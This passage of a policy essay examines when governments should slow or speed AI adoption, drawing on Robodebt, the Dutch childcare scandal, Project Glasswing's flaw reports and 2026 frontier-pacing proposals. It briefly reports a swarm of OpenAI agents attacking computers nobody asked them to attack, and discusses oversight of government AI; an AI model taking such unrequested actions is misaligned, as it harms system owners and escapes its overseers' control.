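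When only a limited number of candidates can be tested, as in drug trials, choosing better ones helps more than lengthening the list. Suppose a funder has $10 million to test new materials at $5,000 each. It can run 2,000 tests, and if one candidate in 20 works, it finds 100 useful materials. An AI model that raised the success rate to one in ten would increase that to 200 for the same money. A model that only added a million candidates of the same quality would leave the total at 100, because the funder could still afford only 2,000 tests.

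## When is slow adoption the better choice?

Australia's government took about three months in 2015 to approve an automated system for recovering welfare payments, and more than four years to stop using it. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia called it "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

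### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only total earnings over a longer period, usually a year. Robodebt averaged that total across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the welfare department demanded money back.

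Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half, and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system calculates from this average that she was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight. It bills her A$6,500 for the 13 fortnights she received benefits, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

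Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then became a student. The government said she owed A$2,754 and took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to an old address and never spoken to her, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* reports that she had actually been overpaid by A$1.48.

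Uneven earnings like Amato's were normal. Only about 5% of people who had earnings while on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year, according to an article on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. For those on youth payments, the share was below 3%.

*Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that before Robodebt, officers examined each mismatch and collected records from employers. The new system made people prove that they owed nothing, in some cases with records going back to 2010. Because this took so little staff time, the department went from opening 20,000 cases in one financial year to nearly 800,000 in the next.

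The government recovered about A$751 million through Robodebt and later had to refund it. Many people went into debt or went without food, and some killed themselves. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include cancelled debts it had never collected. Refunds and the two legal settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, which is still a terrible result for a scheme meant to save A$1.7 billion.

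More time would not necessarily have prevented this. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and in February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would need to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new law was necessary. A tribunal later ruled against averaging many times, but the government kept using it. Another year of preparation would have helped only if someone had used it to show Cabinet the legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that future proposals include any such advice.

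### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, according to DutchNews.nl (2021), so two families with identical finances could get different scores. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications, but the software did not show them why a score was high.

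Tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, were falsely accused of fraud, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay all the childcare allowance she had received since 2008, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). She was billed more than €100,000, and her ordeal lasted nine years. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. The argument over such software continues. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination.

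The software was only partly to blame. Officials had also interpreted the law as requiring parents who made a small error to repay a whole year's benefit, which left them with ruinous debts.

The two cases are poor evidence of how often today's AI makes mistakes, because neither country used a modern language model. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, and the Dutch system produced a risk score. A current model could read a claimant's payslips and would probably detect that averaging conflicts with the law.

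Slow adoption may be the better choice when a government risks automating a bad rule. A caseworker who misunderstands the rules harms the people on one caseload, but software can apply the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people before the first appeal succeeds. Keeping an official in the process may not help if that official can't see the reason for a score or has no time to question it.

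### Missing safeguards in American agencies

American federal agencies listed 445 "high-impact" uses of AI in 2025, in which the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision or action. The agencies are supposed to report how they tested each tool, what effects they expect, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that some of the required information about safeguards was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact tools already in use.

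An agency may have tested a tool thoroughly and failed to fill in the form, so it doesn't follow that 85% of the tools were unsafe. But outsiders can't tell such an agency from one that did no testing, and a person who has lost a benefit may not know that they can appeal.

Some risky tools may also escape the requirements. In 2024 the rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a broader test than the current one. Of the entries Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 32 had lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The same argument could have exempted the Dutch risk score, since officials reviewed the applications it flagged.

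### What an agency gains by waiting

An agency that waits may get a better tool for less money. Suppose a tool costs $10 million to install and saves $4 million a year. An agency that buys it now gains $10 million over five years. If next year's version costs $8 million and saves $6 million a year, the agency gains $16 million over the same five years by waiting, even though it uses the tool for only four of them.

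Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is highest when a buyer can't get its money back and expects to learn something important soon, such as whether the tool works at all.

In this example, though, the agency gains by waiting only because buying now would lock it in. If it could buy now and switch to next year's version for $1 million, it would gain $17 million, slightly more than it would by waiting. A short contract and records that other software can read may therefore benefit the agency more than waiting a year.

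An agency that waits a year for a better AI tool will probably have the same reason to wait the next year. It should wait only if it expects the improvement to be worth more than a year's use of the current tool. While it waits, its staff aren't learning to use or judge AI, which makes the next decision harder.

### What a delay can cost

Breast screening shows how much delay can matter when a tool already has good evidence behind it. In a large German study, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women when they used AI. If the same were true of the two million women England screens each year, screening them without AI would miss about 2,000 cancers that radiologists could have found with it.

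England's three-year trial should show whether that result holds and whether one radiologist can safely do the work of two. Those are good reasons to spend time on a trial. But the trial started nineteen months late, and that delay probably produced much less useful information than the trial will. If the trial eventually leads to national use, and the late start postpones that by the same amount, screening will have missed about 3,200 cancers in the meantime. Some of them would never have caused harm, and it isn't known how many deaths earlier detection would prevent.

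### Does delay lead to a rush later?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that going slowly now could make adoption more dangerous later. It says that pressure on government to automate will probably grow, and that if agencies hold back until a crisis, they may then adopt powerful systems in a hurry and cut corners on testing and security.

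By then, the systems would be more capable and so more dangerous to use without good tests. Fewer companies might be selling them, leaving the government with less bargaining power. Agencies that had started earlier would have had time to train staff, try out safeguards and learn from small mistakes. Forethought also accepts that steady adoption could backfire if officials get used to the risks or want to automate more than they can safely manage.

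In an online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that it offered no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, and doubted that agencies would respond to a conspicuous AI failure by buying more AI. The critic also argued that a government that depends on AI may become reluctant to restrict it. Forethought itself suggests that Microsoft may already benefit from its position as a supplier to the American government, and the critic pointed out that AI companies might end up in the same position. Another commenter was less worried and expected a government that uses a product to understand its benefits and risks better.

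The last objection is easiest to answer, because the crisis could be something other than an AI failure. If foreign hackers broke into government computers, for example, ministers might demand new defences within weeks. Dependence is a more serious problem. An agency with its own experts and a choice of suppliers can better resist pressure from any one company, but adopting AI early doesn't guarantee either.

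Telehealth offers some support for preparing early. When Covid forced American hospitals to offer remote care in 2020, those with electronic records were much more likely to manage it. However, no crisis forced the government to rush Robodebt. It wanted savings in its next budget. More experience with automation would not have made income averaging lawful. Forethought's argument therefore justifies early practice on low-risk work better than it justifies early automation of decisions about people's lives.

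### Officials who can refuse an order

Some of the delay in government adoption of AI protects the public from abuses of power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that their refusal probably prevented something worse. If AI systems replaced such people, there might be nobody left to refuse a leader's orders. An AI that reliably obeyed its user would not protect against a coup planned by that user.

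Leaders of a large bureaucracy need thousands of people to cooperate, which limits what they can do even short of a coup. AI could make it easy for them to monitor and prosecute political opponents. These dangers are greatest in the army, police and intelligence services, where much of the work is secret. AI companies may be unable to detect abuse there because their contracts often forbid them to keep data on how the government uses their models.

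Governments could build replacements for some of these human checks into the systems they buy. Forethought proposes that they keep complete logs of government AI use, automatically report suspicious activity to courts or legislators, and require AI systems to follow the law even when an official orders them to break it. It is unclear which laws such a system should follow and how it should judge doubtful cases. Forethought acknowledges that some of these rules may slow adoption.

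Human officials are an unreliable check too. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, and it still ran for more than four years. An AI trained to follow the law might have objected to income averaging, but ministers could have ignored it or chosen a more obedient system. Logs and alerts sent to an independent body would be harder to ignore, if that body has the power to act on them.

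### Telling useful caution from mere delay

How much caution a decision deserves depends partly on four things, one of which is whether the agency can reverse it. An office can stop using a letter-drafting tool tomorrow and lose little. Australia could refund the money it had taken, but it could not undo the years of distress or the deaths.

The severity of an error matters just as much. A clumsy sentence in a letter is a nuisance, but a false debt can leave a family without food. An agency should therefore be willing to test a debt-collection tool for much longer than a letter-drafting tool, even if both make mistakes equally often.

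People also need a realistic way to appeal. Amato couldn't challenge her debt before the government took her tax refund because she didn't know the debt existed. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies give people a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language how any automated process works, and let independent experts examine its rules and algorithms. An agency that can't yet meet these conditions has a good reason to wait before automating decisions that could harm people, but little reason to keep its staff from using AI to search public guidance.

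The fourth is the quality of the evidence. If a tool has done well in trials on similar people, further delay needs a specific justification, such as a safety test that the trials left out. If nobody has tested it on the agency's own cases, a short delay can be very valuable. If Australian officials had compared averaged income with payslips for 20 people who worked while on unemployment benefit, they could have expected to find about 19 with uneven earnings. They could have done this in a few days, before sending any demands for money.

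## What does this imply for which AI to develop and deploy first?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but they can affect how fast different technologies develop and which comes first. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies, and called this "differential technological development". In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

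Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*. They point to clean energy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from older ones. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), distinguishes defensive technologies, such as vaccines; safety technologies, such as car brakes; and substitutes, such as solar panels that can replace coal plants.

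Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wants people to build technology that favours defence without giving more power to a central authority, because that authority may be the source of the danger.

Three policies are easy to confuse, but examples from software security show the difference. A government practises differential technology development when it pays for research into repairing software flaws before research into exploiting them. It practises differential deployment when it installs an existing repair tool in hospitals before it automates debt collection. A company with a tool that anyone could use to find flaws provides early access for defenders when it gives hospitals and software makers the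 tool a few months before everyone else. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) describes a similar compromise for risky research, in which only trusted researchers or organisations that accept certain terms get access.

### Dual-use tools and bad predictions

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom counted a development that helps both equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country gets it first. A model that finds software flaws comes close to this, because defenders can repair the same flaws that attackers can exploit. Letting defenders use such a model first is an attempt to give them the advantage. Other tools, such as air filters, favour defence whoever gets them first, because they are hard to use in an attack.

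It is also difficult to predict which technologies will be protective. Bostrom's own 2002 article, for example, recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against tiny self-replicating machines. Those machines are still hypothetical, while AI companies now propose limits on superintelligence.

Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and conclude that both are "sometimes viable". Clean energy is a favourable case because governments had decades of warning about climate change. Deployment needs much less foresight than research that may take 20 years to produce anything. A hospital group choosing between two existing tools, for example, can test both on its own work.

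### Why harm can arrive before benefit

In the weak-link model, a benefit needs every essential step to work, but Jones points out that damaging just one step can cause great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that programs better than any person to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Suppose a new hospital service depends on ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten work is

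$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

Now suppose the same hospital has ten computer systems, each with a 90% chance of having the latest security updates. An attacker who needs only one gap has a 65% chance of finding one, even though the hospital is as reliable as it was in the earlier case, where patients needed everything to go right.

This depends on how the hospital arranges its defences. If an attacker has to get past three independent barriers, and each fails 10% of the time, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. Attackers also have to complete several steps to succeed. A thief who breaks into a hospital's network still has to find something valuable, copy it and get paid. Jones's asymmetry is therefore strongest where one failure exposes everything, and an institution can weaken it by separating its systems and keeping backups.

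*reply to vitalik on d acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more pessimistic account of defence. It argues that destroying a place has always been easier than keeping it in order, and that a small lead in intelligence may give a very large lead in offensive power. Either claim could be true of some future weapon. For ordinary cybercrime, there is some evidence from 2026.

### Project Glasswing

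On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and change. It reports them to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, has followed the ledger since its launch. These figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

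| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but not marked fixed. At 15 repairs every eight weeks, repairing them all would take about 50 years.

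More flaws have probably been fixed than the ledger shows. Anthropic updates it only occasionally and in large batches, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so if partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair flaws they find in their own products, nobody outside can count those repairs. Glasswing may have worked well at large companies with paid security teams while overwhelming volunteers, as we would expect if the benefits depend on absorptive capacity.

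Maintainers also have to work out which reports are real. Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2% for its findings, but its newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from that service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. One project can't show the overall error rate, but a maintainer who has just rejected several reports in a row may be slower to open the next one.

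The duplicates suggest that a head start may not last long. Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. That helps if the other finder is honest, but an attacker could find the same flaw. So far attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would be similarly low if early access had let defenders fix the worst flaws in time.

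If each of the 4,866 reported flaws took one working day to check and repair, the work would keep about 22 people busy for a year. A government could easily afford that, but the work is spread over many projects, and somebody who doesn't know a program well can break it while repairing it. AI can draft and test repairs, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each one. Paying existing maintainers for more of their time would probably do more good now than giving them a better tool for finding flaws.

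After a program is repaired, every hospital and water company that uses it still has to install the new version. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is evidence that AI has not yet given attackers an unbeatable advantage. The defences exist, but many organisations have yet to put them in place. A rare attack of a new kind could still do more damage than all the familiar ones, so it would be wrong to stop looking for unknown flaws.

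### A choice between two tools

An AI tool with less potential value can deliver more benefit if institutions can capture a larger share of that value. Suppose a health service can afford one of two tools. The first reorganises appointments across all its hospitals and would be worth £100 million a year if fully used, but the hospitals can capture only 10% of that, or £10 million. The second drafts letters and would be worth £40 million a year, of which they can capture 60%, or £24 million. Plans for beneficial AI often rank tools by what they could do if everybody used them well, which would put the first tool ahead.

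The table shows what happens if the first tool improves, or if the service spends money on training, data and connections that raise its absorption of either tool by the same number of percentage points:

| | Appointments tool | Letters tool |
|---|---|---|
| Today | £10 million | £24 million |
| The appointments tool becomes twice as good | £20 million | £24 million |
| Absorption rises by 15 points | £25 million | £30 million |
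| Absorption rises by 30 points | £40 million | £36 million |

Even if the appointments tool were twice as good, it would still be worth less than the letters tool. But each extra point of absorption is worth £1 million with the appointments tool and only £400,000 with the letters tool, so the appointments tool becomes the better choice once absorption has risen by a little over 23 points. If a 30-point rise cost £50 million, the service would gain £16 million a year over its best option today and recover the money in just over three years. The appointments tool might be out of date by then, but most of the training and cleaned-up data would still be useful with its replacement.

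Misuse can change the answer again. Let $B$ be the benefit of full use, $a$ the share that institutions absorb, $H$ the harm if everyone who wants to misuse the tool can do so, and $m$ the share of that harm that occurs. The net value is

$$V=aB-mH$$

If fraudsters could use a publicly released appointments tool to do £15 million of damage a year, and didn't have to reorganise first, $m$ would be 1. The release would then do £5 million more harm than good at 10% absorption, but £25 million more good than harm at 40%. So whether a technology should be sped up can depend on the institutions that receive it. Early access is worthwhile only if $a$ rises before $m$ does.

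### Building tools that need little reorganisation

Developers can accept that institutions change slowly and build AI that suits them. AI note-taking and DeepMind's hurricane model caught on quickly because they fitted into work that people already did. An agent that can operate an old database through its screens, as a clerk does, might let an office use AI years before engineers replace the database.

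Buterin applies the same reasoning to defence in an imagined future pandemic. Air filters and ventilation protect most people without any action on their part. Later, 60% of people follow simple advice to wear a mask if an air tester detects the virus and to stay home if they test positive. Together with the filters, that is enough to stop the disease from spreading. A defence that works even when 40% of people ignore the advice is much safer to rely on than one that needs perfect compliance.

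Starting with tools that need no reorganisation may also preserve the process that causes the delay. An agent that copies data between two bad systems makes it easier to keep both. Such tools are often easy to misuse as well. A writing assistant that a caseworker can open in a browser is just as convenient for someone forging payslips. The approach is best for defences such as automatic security updates, where ease of use helps the public but not attackers.

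### Investing in institutions first

Forethought recommends starting with measures that make government adoption of AI faster and safer. Several would change purchasing, through a quick route for products that have already passed a security check, standard contract terms for AI, and letting one agency rely on another's approval. Others would build expertise through better pay for technical staff, faster hiring and security clearance, and time for existing staff to experiment on low-risk work. Forethought also recommends that agencies repair their data, replace old systems and set up closed environments for testing AI agents.

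Speed and safety support each other in these cases. An engineer who can test a model helps an agency buy a good one sooner and reject a dangerous one. Clearly separating low-risk from high-risk uses saves months on the low-risk ones and leaves more attention for the others. Forethought warns that agencies will drop safeguards that are too burdensome, particularly in a crisis, so it prefers a few strong ones that software can largely carry out. Safeguards information is missing from the American lists of 2025, which suggests that agencies already struggle with the paperwork.

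Since Forethought published this advice in April 2025, the American government has acted on some of the purchasing ideas, notably through FedRAMP 20x. It has done much less about expertise, and has cut its workforce and closed 18F. Faster purchasing is the less safe half of the plan to adopt alone, because agencies need people who can test the products they buy.

The main objection is that there may not be enough time. English hospitals needed about two decades to get electronic records, and AI developers expect large changes within a year or two. A department that postpones every AI project until its data are clean may never start one. Greater capacity also doesn't guarantee better decisions, since a more capable Australian welfare department could have sent out false debt notices even faster. Forethought also accepts that more government use may increase investment in AI development, which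 would leave less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems.

One approach would concentrate first on particular agencies, including those that test AI, defend computer networks and run national laboratories. This is a reasonable response to the shortage of time, because if one agency learns to test a model well, hundreds of others can use its results.

### Building capacity outside government

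Some of this work can start without the government. Forethought suggests independent auditors who could test AI systems on the government's behalf, or on their own if necessary. It also proposes teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, with instructions and tested tools ready. The aim is to limit the damage if a government stays slow for years and then adopts AI in a rush.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other leading companies. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is only partly right because, unlike a bank, which must accept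 supervision, an AI company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

Outsiders also don't know the organisation's routines. A standby team could install a fraud detector in a week without learning that one group of claimants always looks suspicious because of how an old form recorded their addresses. It would also lack the authority to change the rules or sign the approval. The Defra tests of AI on old code are a better model for such teams because they left the department's staff able to carry on alone. Standby teams could rehearse with agencies once or twice a year for the same reason.

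### Slowing the frontier

The last strategy is to slow the development of the most capable models so that everyone else has time to prepare. Buterin came to it reluctantly, after critics argued that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, somebody would have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up the good kind. His preferred rule would make people legally liable for harm done with AI, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would give hospitals and utilities a strong reason to secure their computers.

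If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and nobody could approve one chip without approving all of them. A pause might therefore also switch off AI that hospitals and benefits offices rely on by then. The more AI they adopt, the more harm a pause would do, unless they keep staff and backup systems that can take over.

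Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is milder. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed this partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

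On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text before its later training:

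$$P=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of words or word fragments in a test, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. If the model always gives the correct word or fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's figures for loss, a closely related measure, and offered to work on shared standards. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. A member of the evaluation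 group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also doubted that perplexity was the right measure, but preferred it to counting computing power because developers now get much of their progress from using computers more efficiently.

Reaching agreement may be harder than finding a good measure. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to do it together. Some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems, as Amodei acknowledges, and an agreement with authoritarian governments would be difficult to verify. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. That is a good reason for governments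 to set the limits, but many of them lack the technical staff to do so.

These proposals would also help public institutions only indirectly. Pachocki's milestone is companies' ability to understand and monitor their models, which a company could reach while hospitals were no better prepared than before. If a hospital always runs three years behind the best models, halving the pace of AI progress would eventually halve the capability gap between its models and the best ones, but its patients would not benefit any sooner.

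Delaying technology can harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and Buterin likewise thinks the harm from delay is hard to overstate. How much harm slowing frontier AI development would add depends on what is holding up the benefits. If an agency takes three years to approve each new model, a one-year pause would still deprive the public of a year's improvement, but three years later. If laboratories already have more promising materials than they can test in a year, however, a pause in AI that proposes new ones would do very little harm.

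Open-source maintainers have a queue of thousands of reported flaws to repair, so they would lose little if better flaw-finding models arrived a year late. Attackers would have to wait too, unless another developer released an equally good model first. The year would be useful only if somebody paid the maintainers to work through the reports and got hospitals and utilities to install the repairs.
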